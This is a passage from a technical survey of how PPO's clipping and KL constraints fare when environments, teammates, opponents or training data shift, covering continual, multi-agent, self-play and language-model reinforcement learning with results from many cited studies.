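Liu and colleagues compared GTR with PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, and SPO, an earlier variant that uses the chi-squared penalty. They averaged each result over three seeds. They used networks with normalization layers and kept the learning rate constant, so feature collapse or annealing is less likely to explain the differences.

In one set of tests, each simulated body kept its shape while its goal changed. A two-legged walker learned to stand, walk and run, a dog learned to stand, walk, run and trot, and each then repeated its sequence. GTR reached peak performance up to 25 percent higher than strong baselines did, and its returns rose faster after each switch. GTR also kept the policy more random, which would make adaptation easier under any limit on policy change.

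In a harder test, the body changed as well. One network trained on HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Humanoid in turn, with a million steps on each, and went through the sequence three times. The four bodies have different sensors and motors, so each had its own input layer and policy output layer. GTR did best in every pass, both in this order and in reverse, and on most tasks it surpassed its earlier scores as training went on.

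GTR also earned the highest return on Craftax, a survival game, over a billion steps. PPO learned to open chests slightly sooner than GTR but kept to a cautious mining strategy, while GTR switched to hunting monsters. Craftax did not change, so this result is about leaving an old strategy, not adapting to a changed environment. When Liu and colleagues widened the clip range on Craftax, PPO performed worse, while GTR learned more slowly but reached the same level.

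Liu and colleagues trained PPO on Procgen with three fixed KL coefficients and with one that fell linearly from 0.1, and all four versions collapsed. They conclude that changing the strength of a KL penalty cannot replace changing its shape. But the case for the Gaussian shape is less clear because the reverse KL penalty had helped on Starpilot, and every variant did better than plain PPO in a separate Starpilot test with a convolutional network.

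Several differences could reconcile these results. A penalty can improve performance for a while and still end in collapse, and the direction of the KL divergence may matter. The strength of the penalty may matter more. With an advantage of 1 and a ratio of 1.2, a reverse KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 pulls the ratio back toward 1 with a force of 0.018, while the surrogate pushes it away with a force of 1. With GTR's weighting on the robots, the pull is 0.96. In the 2017 PPO paper, too, the weakest fixed penalty scored lowest. If the three fixed coefficients on Procgen were also near 0.1, the experiment showed only that weak KL penalties fail. Testing a KL penalty with GTR's weighting would separate the effect of the penalty's shape from the effect of its strength.

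### An ant on changing friction

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature*, that PPO can fail badly when the dynamics keep changing. They trained a simulated ant with eight motorized joints to move forwards, and abruptly changed the friction between its feet and the ground every two million steps. Across 100 runs, standard PPO failed catastrophically. Custom tuning of Adam made the failure less severe, but only changes that acted on the weights or neurons kept performance high for the whole experiment.

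The two million steps at each friction value allow almost 1,000 iterations at 2,048 steps per batch, so PPO would have plenty of time to adapt even with a limit on each update. Tests with constant friction are stronger evidence against slow adaptation as the cause of the failure. In those tests, PPO improved for about three million of the 50 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Results with changing friction were similar, so the changes were not necessary for the failure.

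The networks showed the signs of feature collapse that other researchers found in unchanging environments. Most neurons became inactive, the features covered fewer independent directions, and the weights kept growing. L2 regularization, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step, stopped the growth and reduced the decline in performance. But it made the weights so small that the ant could not consistently behave well.

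The best results came from combining a little L2 regularization with continual backpropagation, a method that keeps replacing the least useful neurons. It measures a neuron's usefulness as a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. The method leaves new neurons alone for a set number of updates. Among the older ones, it regularly picks the least useful, gives it new random input weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. In an image-classification network with 512 neurons in its last layer, this replaced about one neuron in that layer every 200 updates.

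With this method, the ant kept improving throughout the 50 million steps at constant friction, and it lost little or no plasticity when friction changed. Replacing a neuron that contributes almost nothing barely changes the action probabilities, so it would barely change the KL divergence. But these replacements determine whether the network can still learn, which PPO's safeguards don't measure. The experiment shows that PPO's usual safeguards were insufficient. It does not show that they contributed to the failure, because it did not vary clipping or KL control.

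### Three kinds of shift

The ant results don't show whether changing tasks can cause harm that long training alone does not. To test this, Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared a network that kept learning with one that was reset to random weights at the start of each round. Both trained on the same tasks, so a difference in performance at the end of a round reflected the effect of the first network's earlier training.

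Their main test was a small grid world in which the agent collects blue jewels and avoids red ones. Each experiment had ten rounds and five seeds, with 100 versions of the maze in the first round. PPO used a clip range of 0.2 and three epochs throughout. After each round, the tasks changed in one of three ways:

- *Permute* rearranged the parts of the image, so the agent had to learn to see the maze again.
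- *Window* replaced the mazes with 100 new ones.
- *Expand* added 100 new mazes and kept the old ones.

Under permute and window, the network that kept learning did clearly worse than one that started from scratch. The window result is more surprising because the new mazes came from the same distribution as the old ones and needed the same skills. Under expand, earlier training helped the network on the training mazes but hurt its performance on mazes it hadn't trained on.

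Juliani and Ash saw no policy collapse when they trained for longer on a single round, which supports their view that the change of task caused the decline. In the ant experiment, however, PPO collapsed without any change. Together, the results suggest that long training and changing tasks can each damage a network's ability to learn.

The remedies differed greatly:

| Remedy | What it does | Result in the grid world |
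|---|---|---|
| Final layer reset | gives the output layers new random weights after each round | failed under all three shifts |
| Plasticity injection | adds a new output layer and freezes the old one | worse than no remedy under all three |
| CReLU | passes on both the positive and the negative part of each input | worked under window and expand, failed under permute |
| ReDo | resets inactive neurons | helped under permute and window, worse than no remedy under expand |
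| Layer normalization | rescales the values inside the network | restored training performance, unreliable on new mazes |
| Regenerative regularization | pulls weights towards their initial values | helped under all three |
| Soft shrink and perturb | shrinks weights slightly and adds noise at every step | helped under all three |

After every gradient step, soft shrink and perturb replaces each weight w with (1 − β)w + βw₀, where w₀ is a fresh random draw from the distribution used to initialize the weights. In the grid world, β was one millionth. A single step at this setting barely changes the policy, but over a million steps the shrinking alone would reduce a weight to about 37 percent of its starting value. Combining soft shrink and perturb with layer normalization gave the best overall results.

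Weight size was one of the best predictors of decline. Networks with larger weights and more dead neurons tended to lose more performance, but in a joint analysis of five measures, weight size still predicted training performance and the number of dead neurons no longer did. The successful methods all kept weights near their initial scale, which fits the results on the ant. Juliani and Ash acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

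They found a similar ranking on CoinRun, a platform game from Procgen. They also tested two of the remedies on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that never changes but in which the agent keeps reaching new rooms as it explores. Over 20 runs per method, all with a standard exploration bonus, agents that used either soft shrink and perturb or regenerative regularization earned more reward than agents that used neither.

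Shrinking and perturbing the weights helped on CoinRun but did not prevent collapse on Starpilot, although both are Procgen games. Juliani and Ash used 100 levels per round and tuned the strength of each remedy, while Liu and colleagues moved between levels of increasing difficulty. The collapse on Starpilot may also have had a cause other than lost plasticity. Neither group tested the other's setup, so the disagreement is unresolved.

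### When the learner influences its own tasks

In an adaptive curriculum, a program chooses each training task based on the agent's performance, so the environment changes partly because the agent has changed. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues studied this in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (2026). They trained PPO agents in the physics simulator Kinetix for two billion steps, with five seeds per method.

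Prioritized Level Replay, a curriculum method, stores generated levels and replays those where the agent seems to have the most to gain. It estimates this potential gain by comparing the agent's returns with the critic's predictions. A poor critic can therefore damage training through both bad advantage estimates and a bad choice of levels.

The levels came in three sizes. Small levels had at most seven shapes and one joint, and Large levels had up to 16 shapes and six joints. Weights grew at every size, but they grew most on Large levels, where PPO also performed worst. The critic also got worse at ranking states. Obando-Ceron and colleagues measured this with the rank correlation between predictions and actual returns, which is 1 when the critic puts states in the right order. The correlation fell most on Large levels. The curriculum kept giving high priority to levels that the agent rarely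 solved and was probably not learning from.

All this happened with clipping in place. Obando-Ceron and colleagues point out that clipping acts within one round of updates and doesn't stabilize the critic's targets, the advantages or the network's features from one round to the next.

They then made two changes to the critic, weight clipping and HL-Gauss, while keeping the policy's clipped loss, the curriculum rule and the amount of data the same. With HL-Gauss, the critic predicts probabilities for 51 ranges of return instead of a single number. A bell curve spreads each observed return over nearby ranges, and the critic is trained to match the resulting probabilities. Under the usual squared error, a miss of 100 produces a gradient 100 times as large as a miss of 1, but HL-Gauss keeps the gradient on each of the critic's outputs between −1 and 1. This should help after an environment shift,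 when the critic's errors suddenly grow.

Combining weight clipping with HL-Gauss raised returns at all three level sizes and kept the critic's ranking of states much more stable. On Large levels, most of the gain came from weight clipping, and adding HL-Gauss did not consistently help further. The combination also helped with two other adaptive curricula and with domain randomization, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, so the problem is not specific to curricula that respond to the agent.

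On Small levels, Obando-Ceron and colleagues extended training to five billion steps. The standard agent's return declined after two billion steps, while the stabilized agent's return kept rising. They also varied the number of parallel environments while keeping the amount of data fixed. Performance improved up to 2,048 environments but hardly improved between 2,048 and 4,096. The two changes to the critic helped with as few as 128 environments, so they may need less compute than the very large batches that prevented plateaus in earlier Kinetix experiments.

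In a final experiment, the researchers trained agents on Small levels, then Medium, then Small again, without resetting the optimizer's state or the stored levels. They tested the agents on a fixed set of Medium levels throughout. When training returned to Small levels, the standard agent lost much of what it had gained on Medium, and the stabilized agent kept more of it. This test shows how well an agent retains a skill, but not how quickly it adapts to the return of Small levels, and it can't separate forgetting from loss of plasticity.

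Because the policy's loss stayed the same, these experiments are strong evidence that PPO can lose performance through problems that its clipping doesn't fix. They don't show whether a different clip range or KL limit would have improved or worsened performance. Obando-Ceron and colleagues don't claim that large weights caused the decline, and the experiments don't prove it, since weight clipping may help in other ways.

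### Forgetting under a KL limit

An agent that adapts well to a new task may forget the old one, which matters if the old conditions return. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) measured this forgetting for PPO with a target KL of 0.02 per update in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. In some experiments, a simulated cheetah and ant lost and regained legs every million steps. In others, a robot arm trained for two million steps each on closing a tap, pushing a button and closing a drawer, then repeated the sequence. They ran each method with five random seeds.

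They defined forgetting as the average return at the end of one visit to a task minus the average return at the start of the next visit. The task is the same both times, so this difference comes almost entirely from changes in the policy. It belongs to the second part of the earlier formula, which the safeguards act on, but it builds up over all the updates between the two visits.

PPO forgot a great deal on some tasks despite the KL limit. Its success rate at closing the tap was 90 percent, but had fallen by 76 percentage points when the task returned. The success rate fell by 40 points on the drawer task and by only 1 point on the button task. For the intact cheetah, the return fell by about 590 from an average of about 3,890. The ant, which was still learning, often did better when it returned to a task than when it had left.

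A stricter limit on each update was not associated with less forgetting. CPO, a safety-focused method built on TRPO, enforces a KL limit of 0.01. The table gives forgetting as a share of what the agent had learned.

| Environment | PPO | CPO | PPO with elastic weight consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged cheetah | 0.242 | 0.588 | 0.242 |
| Damaged ant | 0.022 | 0.303 | 0.008 |
| Robot arm | 0.440 | 0.560 | 0.366 |

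CPO differs from PPO in other ways, including its safety constraint, optimizer and network size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL limit. Coursey and colleagues suggest that CPO forgets more because it learns each task faster and so has more to forget.

Elastic weight consolidation is closer to a direct remedy. At the end of each task, the learner saves its parameters θ* and estimates how important each one was. On later tasks, it adds this penalty to PPO's loss:

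(λ/2) · Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

F_i is the diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix for parameter i. If we ignore interactions between parameters, the sum is about twice the KL divergence between the saved and current policies in the old task's states, by the same approximation used for the Starpilot penalties. The penalty therefore works like a KL penalty whose reference policy stays fixed when the task changes. PPO's reference policy changes with every batch, so comparing the current policy with it does not reveal a slow drift away from an old skill.

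The penalty modestly reduced forgetting on the ant and the robot arm but did not reduce it on the cheetah. Coursey and colleagues estimated importance from only the last episode of each task, which may have limited the benefit. They also tuned the network size separately for each method, so differences in size may explain part of the result.

The experiments also tracked safety violations, such as exceeding a speed limit or tipping over a coffee mug near the robot arm. Plain PPO had no information about these violations and committed many. The safety-focused methods committed fewer, but their violations also rose at the start of a new task, even though the safety rules had not changed. When the arm switched from the tap to the button, CPO began tipping the mug more, and it did so again when the button task returned. Limits on the size of an update cannot prevent violations that happen before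 the first update on a new task.

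## When other agents are learning too

When several agents train together, each agent's teammates are part of its environment. If a teammate changes its policy, the same action in the same state can lead to a different result, even though the physics and rewards stay the same. PPO limits how much each agent's policy changes, but an agent's results also depend on how much all the other agents' policies change.

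### How two small updates can clash

Suppose two robots have to lift a table, and each decides separately whether to lift or wait. Together they earn 1 if both lift, lose 1 if only one lifts, and get 0 if both wait. If its partner lifts with probability q, a robot earns 3q − 1 more on average by lifting than by waiting. The first robot lifts with probability 0.30 and the second with 0.40, so the first does better by lifting and the second by waiting. With a clip range of 0.2, the first may raise its probability of lifting to 0.36 and the second may lower its own to 0.32.

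After these updates, each robot has moved the wrong way given how the other now behaves. The second now lifts so rarely that the first would do better by waiting, and the first lifts often enough that the second would do better by lifting. Either update alone would have raised the expected reward, by 0.012 or 0.008. Together they raise it by less than 0.006, because they interact in a way that neither robot's data captured.

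The TRPO bound assumes a fixed environment, but each agent's environment changes as its teammates update. The bound still applies if we treat the whole team as a single agent whose action is the list of everyone's actions. The probability ratio is then the joint ratio, the product of all the agents' ratios.

The two standard multi-agent versions of PPO clip each agent's ratio separately. The critic in independent PPO (IPPO) uses only one agent's observations, while the critic in multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) also uses information about the whole team during training. In both versions, the policies use only local observations, and similar agents usually share one network. Clipping each ratio separately only weakly limits changes to the team's joint policy. For example, if 27 agents each have a ratio of 1.2, their joint ratio is about 137.

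### A bound for the whole team

In *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (2023), Sun, Devlin and colleagues looked for a bound that would justify separate ratios. They split the change in an agent's environment into one part per agent by replacing the old policies with the new ones one at a time. With two agents, the team goes from (old, old) to (new, old) and then to (new, new). The parts add up to the whole change.

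For any agent k in a team of N agents with a shared reward, their Theorem 3.7 is

J(new π_k) − J(old π_k) ≥ 1/(1−γ) · ( U₁ + … + U_N − 2Nγξα/(1−γ) )

U_j is the surrogate gain from agent j's update. It is the average of (r_j − 1) · A over the states that agent k visited, where r_j is agent j's ratio. ξ is the largest absolute advantage under any of the intermediate sets of policies. α is the average total variation distance between an agent's old and new policies, summed over all N agents.

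Sun and colleagues conclude that improvement is guaranteed if α is small enough, but at usual discount factors their bound has the same weakness as the one behind ESPO, the early-stopping method. The gains total at most 2ξα. At γ = 0.99, the penalty for N agents is 99N times that maximum, so with five agents it is 495 times the largest possible gain.

*Order Matters* (2023) gives a bound that can guarantee improvement when a team updates one agent at a time. Its penalty multiplies each agent's change by the sum of that change and the changes of the agents that updated earlier, so the penalty shrinks with the square of the changes, as in TRPO. If all N agents change by the same amount and the advantages are exact, the bound can guarantee improvement at γ = 0.99 only if that amount is below about 0.01/(N + 1). This limit is 0.005 for one agent (the same as TRPO's), 0.0017 for five and 0.00036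 for 27. These limits are far too small to use, but they support the idea that each agent's allowed change should shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the team.

### Dividing the allowance

The simplest rule, which Sun and colleagues use, divides the total change the team may make, δ, equally among its N agents. Limiting an agent's probability ratios also limits the total variation distance between its old and new policies, so each agent's clip range should be about δ/N. The table uses δ = 0.5 as an example.

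| | 5 agents | 27 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Total change allowed by a clip range of 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Joint ratio if every ratio is 1.1 | 1.6 | 13.1 |
| Clip range for a total change of 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.019 |
| Joint ratio if every ratio is at that limit | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The calculation assumes that ratios stay in range, which clipping does not ensure. It also covers only the shift caused by agents whose updates are limited. α does not include shifts caused by a human partner, an opponent that learns separately, or a change in the physics, and no clip range for the team can limit them.

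### Clip ranges in StarCraft

Sun and colleagues tested separate clipping on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit against a scripted enemy. On a map with five agents, ratios passed 1.2 with a clip range of 0.1 and reached 1.6 with a range of 0.3. The ratios spread further with more epochs.

The researchers also measured total variation distance during the first policy update, which they extended to 100 epochs. With a clip range of 0.1, every agent's average distance stayed below 0.2. Without clipping, the averages were spread almost evenly between 0 and 0.8. With the clip range fixed at 0.1, the sum of the distances over all agents rose almost in proportion to the number of agents, as the theory predicts.

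A clipping range of 0.1 gave steadily rising returns and did best on all four maps in the main comparison. With ranges of 0.5 and 1.0, learning soon plateaued, especially with 10 or 27 agents. The researchers recommend values between 0.03 and 0.08 for teams that large. However, a range of 0.01 could be too small for teams of five and eight to improve their policies.

These results are good evidence that wide clip ranges hurt team performance, but weaker evidence for the δ/N rule. The maps differ in difficulty as well as team size, and a range of 0.1 worked well on both small and large maps. A direct test would find the best range for the same task with different numbers of agents.

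Joint clipping did better than separate clipping on the maps with 10 and 27 agents, and the gap was widest at a range of 0.5. Sun and colleagues suggest that splitting the team's allowed policy change evenly among agents may work poorly. A simpler explanation is that joint clipping is much stricter at the same setting. If 27 agents all raise their ratios equally, they reach a joint limit of 1.1 when each ratio is only 1.0035. Comparing the two methods at equal total policy change would separate these explanations.

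### Epochs and clip range in the MAPPO study

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested PPO on StarCraft, a football simulator, the card game Hanabi and a set of simple movement tasks. In most of these, PPO matched or beat methods that reuse old data, with a similar amount of experience. IPPO and MAPPO performed alike on most StarCraft maps, which fits the argument by Sun and colleagues that the two methods' critics lead to the same advantages once the critics have converged. But MAPPO's extra information helped in some larger teams. On the map with 27 agents, the better version of MAPPO won 94 percent of battles and IPPO won 70 percent. In five-player Hanabi, MAPPO scored 23.0 on average and IPPO scored 20.8.

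MAPPO got worse when it reused data too often. With 15 epochs, it consistently learned a poorer policy on the StarCraft maps in this test, while 5 or 10 epochs worked well. Splitting each batch into four minibatches made it fail on every map selected for the test. Yu and colleagues recommend at most 10 epochs for hard tasks, 15 for easy ones, and no minibatches. They argue that fewer steps limit how much the agents' policies change between batches, which gives each agent a steadier environment.

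They found a similar pattern for the clip range. A range of 0.05 slowed learning on several maps, but the final results were consistently high and more stable. Ranges of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 often led to worse final policies. They recommend staying below 0.2. However, they also used the same number to clip the critic's loss, which may explain some of the effect.

Their own tuned settings fit neither this advice nor the δ/N rule. They used a range of 0.2 on 19 of the 22 StarCraft maps they list, including those with 25 and 27 agents. The other three maps, where they used 0.05, had only three, five and eight agents. The number of epochs varied more with difficulty than with team size. They used 5 epochs for 27 agents, 10 for 25 agents and 5 for one map with two agents.

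The number of gradient steps may explain why a wide clip range worked for such large teams. Training for five epochs without minibatches takes five steps per batch, compared with 320 in the 2017 robot experiments. With so few steps, many probability ratios may never reach 1.2, in which case the step count, rather than clipping, limits how far the policy moves. Sun and colleagues used 100 epochs when they measured policy change, which made the clip range matter far more.

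*JointPPO* (2024), which trains a single joint policy for the team, reports how the two settings interact. The table gives final win rates in percent, averaged over five seeds.

| Epochs | Clip range 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.0 | 85.3 | 88.1 | 73.1 |
| 10 | 93.4 | 94.1 | 92.2 | 91.3 |
| 15 | 96.9 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 88.1 |

With the narrowest clip range, more epochs kept helping, and 15 epochs gave the best result of all. With wider ranges, 10 epochs did best. A fixed cap on epochs is therefore too simple, at least for joint training, because a narrow clip range can make extra epochs safe. But most of the differences are only a few points, and with five seeds, some may be due to chance.

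### Updating agents in turn

If all but one agent keep their policies fixed, the remaining agent faces an unchanging environment. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses this fact to apply a single-agent bound to each agent in turn. But if the team collects new data after every agent's update, updating each of 27 agents once takes 27 batches.

HAPPO, a sequential version of PPO, avoids this by reusing one batch. Before updating each agent, it multiplies the team's advantage by the ratios of all the agents that have already updated. This corrects for their changes on average, but it can add a lot of noise. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (Le and Ta, 2026) measured the variance of these weighted advantages on a humanoid robot with 17 agents, each controlling one joint. For agents late in the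 order, the variance reached more than a million, compared with a starting value of about 1.

This also shows how poorly clipping each agent's ratio separately limits the ratios. If the ratios of all 16 earlier agents had stayed at or below 1.2, their product could not have exceeded 18.5, and the variance could have grown at most about 340-fold.

Le and Ta cap the product at 1, so earlier agents' updates can reduce the weight of a sample but never increase it. This kept the variance near 1, and the capped version did better than HAPPO in most environments. It was also stable on the StarCraft map with 27 agents, where HAPPO was unstable. But MAPPO, which ignores teammates' ratios, did slightly better than both. In large teams of similar agents, the noise added by correcting for teammates' updates may outweigh the benefit.

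Other work drops the equal split. When agents choose their actions independently, the KL divergence between the team's old and new joint policies is the sum of the agents' individual divergences, so a team can have one total KL limit and divide it unevenly. HATRPO, the sequential version of TRPO, normally gives every agent the same KL limit, but *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (Shek, Shi and Tokekar, 2025) modifies it to divide the total unevenly. *SAT* (2026) uses the same sum to limit updates to teams of models.

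The greedy method works out the best update for each agent, divides its expected gain by its KL divergence, and updates the agent with the highest ratio first. It then subtracts that agent's KL divergence from the total budget and repeats the process. A second method calculates every agent's share of the budget in advance. With the same total budget as HATRPO, the two methods improved final performance over it by 25.2 and 22.5 percent. The greedy method's results varied more.

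This is direct evidence that δ/N can waste part of a team's allowance when agents have different roles. It is less clear why the second method works. In the printed formula, an agent's share depends on its average advantage under its old policy, which is zero when the advantages are exact. The experiments used explicit KL limits, so they don't show how to set unequal clip ranges in MAPPO.

### Noisy advantages and vanishing actions

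When agents share a reward, one can be penalized for a teammate's mistake. If two robots are lifting a table and one lifts correctly while the other tries waiting, the table tips and lifting gets a negative advantage. *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wijesundara, Baisero and colleagues, 2026) argues that such noise pushes ratios out of range, where clipped samples have no gradient to bring them back. The probability of a useful action can then fall close to zero.

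The MARS method replaces clipping with a penalty proportional to r + 1/r − 2, where r is the probability ratio. The penalty is the same for halving a probability as for doubling it, and it grows without limit as r approaches zero. A quadratic penalty, (r − 1)², never exceeds 1 when r is below 1, so a large negative advantage can outweigh it.

Wijesundara and colleagues compared MARS with MAPPO and with a quadratic-penalty method on 47 cooperative tasks in eight environments, with ten seeds each. MARS matched or beat both in every environment. Its largest gains over MAPPO were in tasks with rare rewards, where it scored 0.71 against 0.36 on warehouse robots and 0.72 against 0.49 on a maze exploration game. In StarCraft-like battles, MARS scored 0.92 and MAPPO scored 0.89.

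MARS had 80 tuning trials per task and MAPPO had 40, because MARS has an extra setting. In a further test on two tasks, MAPPO had separate upper and lower clipping limits and the same 80 trials. Its smallest ratios still fell during training while those of MARS stayed steadier, which makes tuning a less likely explanation for the difference. The results suggest that the shape of the limit matters in teams, as well as its size. They do not show how the limit should change with the number of agents.

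### Opponents outside the learner's control

The enemy units in the StarCraft experiments follow a fixed script, so they count as part of an unchanging environment. An opponent that learns changes the environment. In self-play, where an agent trains against itself, PPO also limits the opponent's updates, but the theorem by Sun and colleagues does not apply because the players don't share a reward. Small updates can also fail to produce overall progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can drift from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, even if every update improves its play against the current opponent.

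A common remedy is to control which opponents the agent meets. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) draws a fixed opponent for each episode from a pool of saved past policies, so the mix of opponents changes only when the pool does. The choice of pool matters too. In *ShuttleArena* (2026), a badminton simulation, PPO tended to level off after about three million steps when it played mostly against the newest versions of itself. The researchers then switched to a broader mix of opponents.

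Training against saved opponents doesn't always help. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), PPO's win rate in the card game was 1 to 3 percentage points higher after training against its current, constantly changing policy than after training against saved versions. A changing opponent can be a useful curriculum because it gets stronger as the learner does.

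*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, with more than 7,000 training runs on five games. It measures exploitability, which is how much an ideal opponent could gain against the trained policy. Methods designed specifically for such games did not outperform general policy gradient methods like PPO. This is strong evidence that PPO can cope with an opponent that learns alongside it, but the study compared whole algorithms, so it does not show how much clipping contributed.

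Some versions of PPO for self-play also pull the policy towards a reference policy that is fixed or changes slowly. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) builds on two of these versions. One uses a uniform policy as the reference, and the other uses a moving average of past parameters. This pull can limit drift over many updates, as elastic weight consolidation can.

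An opponent can also learn after the agent has stopped. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze trained policies for the fighting game Street Fighter and trained new PPO agents to beat them. Policies from two-player training were mostly harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, but the new agents still found weaknesses in them. As with other environment shifts, PPO's limit on updates cannot protect a policy that is no longer being updated.

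## Clipping and KL control in language model training

When PPO trains a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token, chosen from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more. The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response. It comes from either a program that checks the answer or a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people would prefer.

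### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps PPO's clipped ratio for every token but drops the critic, which is usually about as large as the language model itself. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes this change as a turning point for training models to reason, because it saves so much memory.

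GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in response i gets the advantage A_i. If two of eight responses are correct and receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0, each token in a correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each token in a wrong one has about −0.58. Correct steps in a wrong response therefore become less likely too. If all eight responses receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

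The usual TRPO bound doesn't cover this setting, because language model training normally leaves out discounting and the bound's penalty is infinite at γ = 1. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version for responses of at most T tokens:

J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ L′ − 2ξT(T − 1)α²

Here L′ is the surrogate gain, ξ is the largest absolute reward, and α is the largest total variation distance at any token position. L′ is at most 2ξTα, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if α is below 1/(T − 1). For a 1,000-token response (T = 1,000), that limit is about 0.001, a fifth of the limit for a robot with γ = 0.99. The second bound uses the average distance, but its penalty is always at least twice the largest possible gain, so it can never guarantee an improvement. As with TRPO, the evidence that these methods work comes from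 experiments.

### Two KL terms

Papers on language models use "KL" for two different quantities. The KL divergence to the behaviour policy compares the new policy with the one that generated the current batch. It limits a single update, and its reference point changes with every batch. The KL divergence to a reference model compares the current policy with a frozen copy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. GRPO's original objective subtracts β times this second divergence.

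Many updates that each stay within a KL limit can still add up to a large change, and only the reference term measures this drift. But the reference term has no gradient at the start of training, when the policy and the reference are identical, so it doesn't prevent a large first step.

### Stale samples, new prompts and new rewards

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split each token's true ratio into two factors:

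π_new / q_old = (π_old / q_old) × (π_new / π_old)

Here q_old is the probability from the software that generated the text, and π_old is the probability that the training software computes with the same weights. The first factor would be 1 if both programs computed the same probability. The second factor reflects staleness, the change in the weights since the model produced the sample.

Staleness grows when the trainer uses one large batch for several updates, or updates the model while generation is still running. It is hard to avoid for long tasks. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) note in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that some coding episodes finish in minutes while others take hours or days, and that making the trainer wait would leave expensive hardware idle.

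Clipping works poorly on very stale data when the limits are either too narrow or too wide. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports runs at a staleness setting of 1,024. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, more and more tokens fell outside the range and accuracy levelled off early. With limits of 0 and 5, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion parameters, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours in total. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. With one update per batch, the plain policy gradient with a correction for the sampler was the most stable method. With several updates per batch, training needed both clipping and Routing Replay, which makes the trainer reuse an earlier choice of subnetworks so that a change in routing doesn't distort the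 ratio.

The prompts can change too. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards prompts that the model always or never answers correctly, so the mix of prompts shifts as the model improves. A new reward model changes the advantages but leaves every ratio at 1, just as the environment shifts described earlier do. GRPO should cope better than standard PPO in one respect, since it has no critic whose predictions become outdated. But most studies of collapse use maths problems and a fixed rule for checking answers, so there is little evidence on how clipping or KL control affects recovery from a new reward model.

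### When the denominator is wrong

One program, such as vLLM, generates text quickly, and another computes gradients. Even with identical weights, the two programs can round differently because they add numbers in a different order. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. Most training uses finer formats, so the errors are much smaller, but they pass through many layers.

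*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured this mismatch on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The average difference in log-probability was tiny, but in some batches the largest was close to 1. That is a factor of about 2.7 in probability, well outside the interval from 0.8 to 1.2 set by a clip range of 0.2.

A training program has two ways to fill in the denominator of the ratio, and both have a flaw:

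- It can recompute the old probabilities with the training software. Every ratio then starts at exactly 1, but the denominator no longer describes the policy that produced the data. If the sampler picks a token 2 percent of the time and the trainer puts its probability at 1 percent, the token turns up twice as often as the trainer's policy would choose it. It should get a weight of 0.5, and it gets 1.
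- It can use the sampler's own probabilities. The denominator is then right, but the gradient still improves the trainer's version of the policy, which differs slightly from the version that will generate the next batch.

To test how much this matters, the researchers built VeXact, a text generator whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. They first trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts using REINFORCE, with one update per batch and no clipping. With vLLM as the generator, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the score on held-out competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward rose to 0.753 and the held-out score to 0.534. The generator was the only difference, which is strong evidence that numerical mismatch alone can ruin a run.

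GRPO's clipping did not prevent the problem. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With recomputed probabilities, it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665. With the sampler's probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there.

The usual KL monitoring did not detect the early decline in reward. For the first 700 steps, the KL estimators k1 and k3 stayed close to their values in the healthy VeXact run, while the reward was already falling. Both estimators used recomputed probabilities in the denominator, so they did not measure the mismatch.

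### Correcting for the sampler

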